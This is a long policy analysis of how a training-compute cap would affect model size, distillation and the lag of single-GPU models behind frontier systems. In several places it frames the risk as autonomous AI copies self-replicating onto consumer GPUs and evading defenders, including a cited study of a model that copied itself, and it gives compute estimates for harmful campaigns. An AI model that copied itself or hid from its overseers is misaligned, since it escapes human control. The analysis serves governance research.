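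The supply of text may limit this strategy. To use up 10^24 FLOP with only 3 billion active parameters, a developer would need 56 trillion tokens. Repeating text is a poor substitute, since *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit to repeated data more than dense ones do, meaning they learn the particular text rather than patterns that carry over to new text. Its experiments used models with at most a billion active parameters, so the effect could differ in larger models. Synthetic text, written by other models, can add to the supply, and about 10 trillion of *K2-Horizon*'s tokens are synthetic. A developer that still ran out of text before compute would raise the number of active parameters to 10 billion or more, and 17 trillion tokens would then be enough.

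### What developers short of chips have built

No government has enforced a training-compute cap, so the closest real test is the shortage of chips in China. The United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the chip bans rather than money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

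If scarce compute leads developers to build small models, the effect should be visible in the models DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 come from the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), and those for the other models come from the companies' own reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 document. Training compute is calculated from the number of active parameters and training tokens. Kimi K3 is assumed to have used as many training tokens as Kimi K2. If it used more, its training compute is higher than the table shows.

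| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 336 GB |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 500 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 800 GB |
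| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1,400 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026), compact | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 142 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026), compact | 748 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 374 GB |

DeepSeek's flagship model more than doubled in total parameters in less than two years, and Moonshot AI's nearly tripled in one. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Days later Moonshot AI announced the largest open model so far.

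DeepSeek's compact models have grown even faster. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the company's small model of 2024, has 15.7 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active, according to *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026). It would run on a cheap gaming card, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs a desktop or server with more than 142 GB of memory. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which its developers still call compact, has 552 billion ordinary parameters plus 196 billion in a lookup memory, of which it uses a few entries at a time. Moonshot AI has also released a much smaller model, Kimi-Linear-48B, with 48 billion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) points out that Kimi K3 arranges its attention layers in the same pattern at 58 times the size, so the small model may have served partly as a trial for the large one.

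All six models in the table would break a 10^24 cap, including the compact ones.

Chip scarcity seems to have kept the number of active parameters low. Meta, which had plenty of chips, trained the dense Llama 3.1 405B in 30.8 million H100 hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million hours on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia made to comply with export rules, and got comparable or better results. DeepSeek-V3 took an eleventh of the chip time and has an eleventh of the active parameters, but it has two thirds more parameters in total, so it needs more memory. Companies with plenty of chips have since adopted mixture-of-experts designs too, so scarcity can't be the only reason for them.

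Research topics offer better evidence that scarcity encourages small models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared policy documents, model releases, code repositories and scientific papers before and after the controls. After October 2022, Chinese researchers put relatively more work into compression, cheaper fine-tuning, efficient inference and AI on small devices, all of which make small or shrunken models more useful. The study shows an association but doesn't establish the cause, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls, which gave researchers everywhere new reasons to study cheap inference. The study also found that Chinese developers copied open language-model projects to work on them much more often around new US restrictions, while American developers' copying hardly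 changed. This suggests that scarcity encourages open release, which is relevant to concerns about autonomous copies, but open models can be any size.

The chips available to run finished models may also limit the sizes developers choose. In *Small by Design or by Default?*, a newsletter essay from March, Jason (2026) asked why leading Chinese models all had between 230 billion and about a trillion parameters. Jason argues that the best inference hardware Chinese companies could get was a server with eight H200s, which can hold at most about 836 billion parameters at 8 bits each. Developers would then have no reason to train a model they couldn't serve cheaply. Jason also reports that Moonshot AI had told investors it wouldn't pursue aggressive growth in parameters.

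Developers soon exceeded this supposed limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nearly twice as many parameters, though its developers stored the experts at 4 bits, so the weights should still fit in one eight-H200 server. Memory may well have influenced that design. Kimi K3 doesn't fit in such a server even at 4 bits. Moonshot AI built it anyway, although the company was so short of compute that it had to pause new subscriptions after the launch, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. In any case, a cap on training would not limit the memory of inference chips.

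Developers' explanations suggest that they favor larger models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" and announces more pre-training compute for the next generation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then used about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the Flash version does worse on knowledge tests because it has fewer parameters, but can match the Pro version in reasoning when given more time to think. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI's report argues that open models had stayed near a trillion parameters for too long and would fall further behind the best closed models unless pre-training caught up.

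The Chinese case gives little support to the claim that scarce compute leads to small models. It fits much better with the narrower claim that developers short of compute keep active parameters low but use memory freely. Nobody knows what they would have built with unlimited chips, and those models might have been even larger.

### How a cap differs from a chip shortage

A company short of chips can still choose how to use the ones it has. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that developers, including MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), spend most of their research compute on experiments and other work, not the final training run. A company with few chips can therefore still produce a very large model by running fewer experiments. It can also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, as Epoch AI notes. A cap on each training run rules out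 the first option completely, and a well-monitored cap would rule out the others too. Kimi K3 shows that a company short of chips may choose to build a huge model, but not that anyone could build one as good with 10^24 FLOP.

A company with few chips wants a low active parameter count partly because it has to serve its customers with the same few chips it trains on. Under a cap that restricts only training, a rich company could have far more inference chips than it needs, so it would have less reason to keep its models small. It could serve a model near the compute-optimal size, or a sparse one with a very large total parameter count.

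Competition could also push developers toward larger models. Chinese developers build large models partly to catch up with American ones, and a cap that applied to everyone would leave no distant leader to catch. But it would also give all developers the same training-compute budget. Adding experts would then be one of the few legal ways left to get ahead, along with better data and algorithms, and the draft treaty restricts algorithm research.

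Scaling down existing flagship models gives a rough estimate of their size under a cap. If a developer keeps the same share of active parameters and the same number of tokens per parameter as DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, training compute grows with the square of model size, as it does for dense models. A limit of 10^24 FLOP then allows 370, 580 or 510 billion total parameters, respectively. The largest of these is about a third the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would take up 185 to 290 GB, so each copy would need three or four H100s.

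## How much can distillation put into a small model under a cap?

With 10^24 FLOP, a developer can train a 29-billion-parameter model on about 5.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Distillation is the most obvious way to make up for the smaller amount of text. The developer trains the small model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher). The student then benefits from the compute that went into training the teacher.

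### Two ways to learn from a teacher

Ordinary training text has one next token at each position. If a manual reads "the server refused the connection", the model learns to make "connection" more likely after the first four words. A teacher model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, say 70% to "connection", 20% to "request" and 1% to "password". In the original form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce these probabilities, so it learns more from each position, including which other words would have fitted and how well.

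A developer usually needs the teacher's weights to get the probabilities, because companies that sell access to closed models return text and at most a few probabilities per token. The teacher and student normally also have to split text into the same tokens. Storing the probabilities takes a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, they take up 300 KB for every position in the text, so developers either store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens or run the teacher alongside the student during training.

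A simpler method is to fine-tune the student on answers written by the teacher, as if they were ordinary text. Anyone with paid access to a closed model can collect such answers and keep them after the access ends. Epoch AI points out that people now call this distillation too, although the word first meant only matching the teacher's probabilities.

A student that reads only the teacher's answers never sees how to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the answer and the teacher rates every token of it:

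score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token 10% and the teacher would have given it 40%, the score is positive and training makes the token more likely. If the numbers are reversed, training makes it less likely. The teacher normally has to be available throughout training, but *SWE-OPD* (2026), a study of coding agents, also got improvements from scores the teacher had computed in advance, even for two models that split text into different tokens.

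### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested the matching of probabilities as a replacement for ordinary pre-training. The team, mostly at Apple, trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and measured how well they predicted English web text. The results fit a formula of this form:

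student error = teacher error + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor g grows as the teacher gets better than the student could have become without a teacher. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. As the teacher improves, the student improves up to a point, then gets worse because it can no longer imitate the teacher closely enough. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

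Whether distillation saves compute depends on what one counts. With the usual rules of thumb, the full bill is

total compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × teacher's parameters × D + 6 × teacher's parameters × teacher's tokens

The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher to get probabilities for the student's text, and to train the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues find that if a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training generally gives a better model for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists, or will also serve customers or other students, distillation gives a better model up to a certain amount of compute, beyond which ordinary training catches up. This threshold is higher for larger students. The experiments used far less than 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for a 29-billion-parameter student is a guess.

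Running the teacher can also take a lot of compute. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would use about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to compute probabilities for 5.8 trillion tokens, which is more than it takes to train the 29-billion-parameter student on them. If an agreement counted the teacher's compute toward the cap, the student could train on only 2.6 trillion tokens.

Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's written answers takes far less compute. DeepSeek, for example, used 800,000 samples from its model DeepSeek-R1, which Epoch AI estimates at about 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on this text once takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or a little more than a day on sixteen H100s at half their peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took around 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much. The student must already be pre-trained for the fine-tuning to help.

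### What distilled models have achieved

DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards correct answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on its output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, while the teacher, which has 21 times as many parameters, solved 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained a base model of the same size as the student for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher, and it solved 47.0%.

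Alibaba ran a cleaner comparison of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6%, while distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and raised it to 74.4%. Distillation also increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 tries from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern. Its explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, while a stronger teacher can show it new ways to reason.

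The advantage isn't always this large. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral that averaged 60.7 with distillation and 58.9 with reinforcement learning alone.

Developers have since turned to agents, which matter more for replication than contest mathematics does. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on recordings of coding agents at work. The best one fixed 61.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, which are real bugs from public projects. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) distilled several specialist teachers into one 35-billion-parameter agent, which its developers say can compete with trillion-parameter models on many difficult tasks. Either model would fit on a gaming graphics card at 4 bits per parameter.

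Students that already perform well gain less from distillation. In *SWE-OPD*, distilling a 27-billion-parameter teacher into a 9-billion-parameter student raised the student's score from 35.9% to 39.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs. On a narrow skill, a student can come close to a much larger teacher. In Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*, the student answered in Thai when asked for Lao before distillation. Afterwards, it reached 93% of the translation score of a teacher about a hundred times its size. Together AI sells the training service it used, so it has an interest in reporting good results, and translation into one language is weak evidence of how well a distilled model would work as an agent.

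Small models can also improve for reasons other than distillation. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself in the study by Air and colleagues, scores 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 76.2% for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, according to Alibaba Cloud. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports that it also leads on Terminal-Bench 2.0, by 59.3% to 52.5%. The two models are from different generations, so better data and training methods could explain as much of the gain as distillation.

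Epoch AI tries to separate these causes in its analysis of how developers with little compute keep up. These developers can invent better methods themselves, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' output. Epoch AI doubts that they invent faster than better-resourced rivals, who can run more experiments. They clearly do copy methods. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But the leaders can copy too, so copying does little to close the gap.

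Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the compute needed several-fold but probably not tenfold, though it admits the evidence is thin. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 seems to have cut compute by a factor of a hundred or more for the same score on a mathematics test, but only a few-fold on graduate-level science questions. Olmo 3, an open model, beat comparable models with a sixth as many training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training method. If "several-fold" means three to five, a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like an ordinary one trained with 3 to 5 × 10^24, about the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B. Better algorithms would bring the same gain in twelve to eighteen months at the rate of progress Scher and colleagues assume.

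### Teachers that predate the cap

The best teachers would already exist when a cap took effect, and today's open-weight models aren't far behind the closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3. Developers could lose access to closed teachers more easily. According to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, Chinese developers turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI acted against distillation. But developers can still use the answers they have already collected. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, one of three companies that Anthropic accused of training on Claude's output, may have gathered 100 billion tokens.

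A developer wouldn't have to train a new student either. Qwen3-32B took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times the draft treaty's cap, and its weights are public. The draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would still let a developer train it on another 520 billion tokens, about 130 times the text in DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. In the first years of a cap, the most capable small models would therefore probably be old ones with new post-training. Reusing old models makes distillation the way to gain capability that takes the least compute, and it means that much of the possible gain doesn't depend on developers building small models in response to the cap.

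The gain from distillation should eventually run out, because a student can learn from Kimi K3.1 Pro only what that model can do, and under a cap nobody trains a much stronger replacement. If reinforcement learning alone mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, the lack of stronger teachers would severely limit small models.

The loss of teachers under a cap may make little difference to small students for a while, because the capacity gap already keeps them from making full use of the teachers they have. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, distilled 24 different teachers into a student with 1.7 billion parameters. The largest improvement on knowledge and reasoning tests, 4.3%, came from a teacher the same size as the student but trained on six times as much text. A teacher with 8 billion parameters and the same amount of text gave only 2.8%. Even a teacher with the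 same size and training as the student, but a different random start, gave 1.5%. A capped developer could train a teacher of this last kind, though it would offer much less than Epoch AI's several-fold saving.

Developers can also make new teachers without a larger pre-training run. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 160 hours on 32 A100s. It then transferred what the training had changed to a 7-billion-parameter model in about four hours on eight A100s. Reinforcement learning on the larger model would have taken about 320 hours. Even if the A100s had run at their full rated speed, training the small model would have used less than 6 × 10^21 FLOP, far below the draft's limit on post-training.

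How far this can go is less clear. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and tested every pairing of teacher and student. Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student ended up better than the teacher. But when the researchers had each student teach the next larger model, every such chain ended with a lower score than learning directly from the smallest teacher. When teacher and student were the same size, distillation gave almost exactly the same score as reinforcement learning on the student itself. So distillation takes little compute to spread an ability that some model already has, but there is little sign that repeating it produces new ability. After a cap, new ability would have to come mainly from reinforcement learning and better methods.

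### What a small model can't hold

A model file can't contain more information than its size allows, and part of the space has to hold grammar, arithmetic and programming skill. The download of Kimi K3 is more than a hundred times larger than that of a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. How efficiently models use the space is hard to measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) draws on a hypothesis that models acquire knowledge in separate units and can hold a number of them proportional to their parameter count. If so, a better teacher can change which facts a small model knows but can't increase the total by much.

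The Qwen3 family gives some idea of which abilities models lose first as they get smaller. The table shows the models' scores, in percent, when they reason before answering. Alibaba distilled all of them except the largest.

| Parameters | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 72.9 | 65.7 | 90.9 | 68.4 |
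| 14 billion | 70.4 | 63.5 | 88.6 | 64.0 |
| 8 billion | 67.3 | 57.5 | 87.5 | 62.0 |
| 4 billion | 65.6 | 54.2 | 83.7 | 55.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 36.8 | 33.2 | 73.9 | 40.1 |
| 0.6 billion | 15.1 | 12.3 | 55.6 | 27.9 |

Down to 4 billion parameters, the mathematics score falls by only a tenth. The science score falls more than it seems to, because guessing on the four-choice questions already gives 25%. Counting only points above 25%, the smallest of these four models has lost almost 30%. Below 4 billion parameters, all the scores fall steeply. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 student, with 1.5 billion parameters, shows the same imbalance between skill and knowledge. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME 2024 by 28.9% to 9.3% but lost on GPQA Diamond by 33.8% to 49.9%. These exams test reasoning as well as facts, so they measure only indirectly how much knowledge a model stores.

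Sparse models can hold more knowledge than dense models with the same number of active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses fewer active parameters than the 4-billion-parameter model but outperforms the dense 14-billion-parameter model, scoring 89.5% on MMLU-Redux and 65.8% on GPQA Diamond. This gives a developer under a training-compute cap another reason to add experts.

Long tasks are another weak point, mostly for the smallest models. *SOD* (2026) trained students to use tools while solving problems. Its 1.7-billion-parameter student kept only 69.8% of the performance of a teacher just over twice its size, compared with 58.9% under standard on-policy distillation. The evidence for models around 30 billion parameters is mixed. The best agent in *Open-SWE-Traces* drops from 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified to 36.8% on SWE-bench Pro, but SWE-bench Pro is harder for larger models too. The 35-billion-parameter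 agent in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* did well on long tasks.

Distilled models may also perform better in tests than in use. Epoch AI warns that developers tend to optimize them for particular benchmarks, and that OpenAI's "mini" models do noticeably worse on tasks that need a lot of recall. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about a hundred times larger than a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

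### Looking facts up instead

An agent doesn't need to remember everything. Most of what it needs to know to administer a server is in public documentation, so a model that doesn't know a command's options can read the manual on the machine or, if it has internet access, search online. A good harness can also keep notes, run tests and return error messages, so that the model can find its own mistakes. The training of the 35-billion-parameter agent included a teacher for tool use, and the agent's results suggest that skill with tools can make up for a lot of missing parameters.

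Looking things up uses memory, because everything the agent reads goes into its cache. Three long manual pages could fill the space that a 4-bit 27-billion-parameter model leaves on an RTX 3090, unless the harness removes old text. The agent also has to detect when it lacks information. A missing command produces an error message that prompts it to search, but it has no reason to look for a kind of server weakness that the model never learned about.

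## How far do single-GPU models trail the frontier, with and without a cap?

New capabilities usually appear first in the largest models and reach small ones later. That delay determines how soon a gaming GPU could run a model with a dangerous skill, and how much better defenders' models are by then. A training-compute cap would affect both the timing and the defenders' lead.

### The 2025 estimate

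In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long models that fit on one top gaming card lag behind the frontier. It assumed 4-bit weights, about 7 GB of cache for a context of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GB of overhead. These assumptions limited models to 28 billion parameters on the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the 32 GB RTX 5090. It then fitted one trend line to the best open models within these limits and another to the best models of any size, and measured the average time between them.

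| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

For example, the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

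Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The results fit this warning, since the lag is longest on the only measure without an answer key. The other three measures overlap, because the Artificial Analysis index includes MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

The size limits depend heavily on the assumption of a short context. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase the cache to about 16 GB. An RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters, unless the model uses a newer design with a small cache. On the other hand, Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory. Offloading or rougher rounding would shorten the lag a little but reduce speed or quality.

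### The lag in 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, provides newer data. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on it since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The table pairs each of six models that fit on a gaming GPU at 4 bits per weight with the first model of any size that scored at least as high.

| Single-card model | Released | Score | First model to reach that score | Lag |
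|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months |
| Phi-4 (15B) | December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 6 months |
| gpt-oss-20B | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 | 15 months |

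The lag was shortest around the end of 2024 and has grown since. These lag estimates are rough because the scores are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score is 142.1 to 148.1, which puts its lag between 8 and 16 months.

By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the best score to 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The frontier had first reached the level of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 19 months earlier. Epoch AI's data end in August and don't include Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newer single-GPU models. The current lag is therefore probably shorter than 19 months, but there is no sign that it has returned to the 6 to 12 months of 2025.

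Much larger open models are closer to the frontier. Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a public closed model first reached its score on one long-running index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3 because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. So in April 2026, fitting a model on a gaming card seems to have added eight months or more to the delay for open models in general. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case all these lags are underestimates.

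### Private tests and long tasks

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, tests the worry about tuning to benchmarks by comparing results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The analysis covers open models in general, but Epoch AI expects the problem to be worse for small ones.

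The research group METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and finds open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, close to the general lag of four months. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about seven hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model on hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind.

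These figures describe the largest open models, and the evidence on long tasks is thinner and less favorable for single-card models. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes running Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters in a small software business. The workstation card paid for itself within three months, but Ellis couldn't trust the models to run unsupervised. They got stuck in endless loops and made things up, most often when compressed to fit a consumer GPU. This is one user's experience, but the loops matter for autonomous copies because nobody is there to restart them.

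Small models do much better on everyday questions. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared local models with frontier models on real user queries. Tunguz (2026) reports its results in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*: the best local model gave an equal or better answer 23.2% of the time in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. A small model can be nearly as useful as a frontier model in a chatbot and still fail halfway through a long job as an agent.

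### Puri's study of 5,000 models

The most-cited kind of evidence for fast shrinking concerns model size rather than delay. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the American research organization RAND, collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, science, knowledge and following instructions. For a given score and date, Puri took all the models above that score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%.

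There are reasons to treat the tenfold figure with caution. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard stopped in February 2025, so the trend can't include the small reasoning models released since. The measure also depends on what people upload. If hobbyists post hundreds of variants of one good small model, the smallest quarter shifts downward even though the smallest capable model hasn't changed. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have fitted models to the tests.

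Puri also estimated the computing power that four harmful campaigns would need, based on real cases and on models with at most 30 billion parameters.

| Campaign | Simulated scale |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees in two weeks |
| Political disinformation | About 65,000 posts from 13,000 fake accounts in two weeks |
| Fake nude images for extortion | About 100,000 images in a month |
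| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Live conversation with replies within one or two seconds |

Puri measured how much computing power each piece of text, image or speech requires on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2017. Because thousands of employees or posts can vary in many ways, Puri repeated the calculation with different assumptions, then widened the resulting range tenfold in each direction. For all four campaigns, one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle much of the range. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than even the upper estimates require.

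Arithmetic supports this for the disinformation campaign. Its 65,000 posts would total 6.5 million tokens at 100 tokens each. A 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090 writes at most 69 tokens per second, so it could write them all in about 26 hours.

The simulations measure how much computing the campaigns need, not whether they would succeed. Puri says it isn't proven that models of this size are good enough, but cites studies of persuasion and fake media in which small models did well. In the email case, the attacker already controls the company's email accounts, and a person runs each of the four campaigns. The study therefore shows that cheap hardware can produce harmful content in bulk, which is much easier than finding and taking over new machines.

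### What better algorithms do for leaders and followers

The lag exists because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with two functions:

operations = hardware efficiency (money spent)

performance = algorithmic efficiency (operations)

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders also move ahead. Unless performance has a ceiling, the leaders therefore stay in front while their older abilities spread. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a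 leader's discovery of an ability and its wide spread the critical period. Governments and companies can use this period to prepare defenses, partly with the leaders' better models.

A training-compute cap fixes the number of operations in the second equation. Leaders can no longer use cheaper hardware or more money to train larger models, so only better algorithms raise their performance. Smaller developers can still spend more until they reach the cap. The cap therefore leaves the access effect almost unchanged but removes the main source of the performance effect.

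Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), think the gap will eventually shrink even without a cap. According to the summary in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), they compare a leader whose spending on training grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. The leader pulls away at first, but the gap in prediction error peaks and then narrows, because each further reduction in error takes much more compute than the last, while better chips and algorithms help both developers.

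With a cap, the gap would start to narrow at once. DeepMind's formula implies that the part of the error that training can remove falls roughly as compute to the power −0.175. If better algorithms triple the value of everyone's compute each year and nobody trains with more operations, the gap in error between a large and a small training run shrinks by about 17% a year and halves in under four years.

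This argument has limits. Prediction error is not the same as ability, and the MIT researchers are unsure that their model holds for training on synthetic data or for systems that learn skills beyond imitating people. They also point out that small differences can decide a contest between opponents, and an autonomous copy hiding from defenders faces such a contest. Finally, a meek model is cheap to train but may not fit on a gaming card.

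### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is usually estimated as the rate at which the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. Compute-optimal model size scales with the square root of training compute, so the same rate can be used to calculate how fast models at that level could shrink under a cap.

| Estimate for language models | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Size falls each year by a factor of |
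|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) | 3 | 1.7 |
| MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, from a doubling of effective compute every eight months | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Pilz and colleagues, from a halving every 10 to 25 months | 1.4 to 2.3 | 1.2 to 1.5 |

These rates are far below the tenfold shrinkage that Puri found. The difference probably comes partly from how Puri measured shrinkage and partly from overtraining and distillation. A cap would leave less room for overtraining, so models newly trained under one would probably shrink at a rate closer to 1.7-fold than tenfold.

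The dates depend heavily on how fast the model size needed for a given performance falls. Scaled down to the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, today's Chinese flagships would have 370 to 580 billion parameters in total. If the size needed to match the performance of these scaled-down models fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, an equally good model would reach 40 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a 32 GB card, after four to five years. At Puri's rate, it would take about one year.

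### When would today's best model fit on a gaming card?

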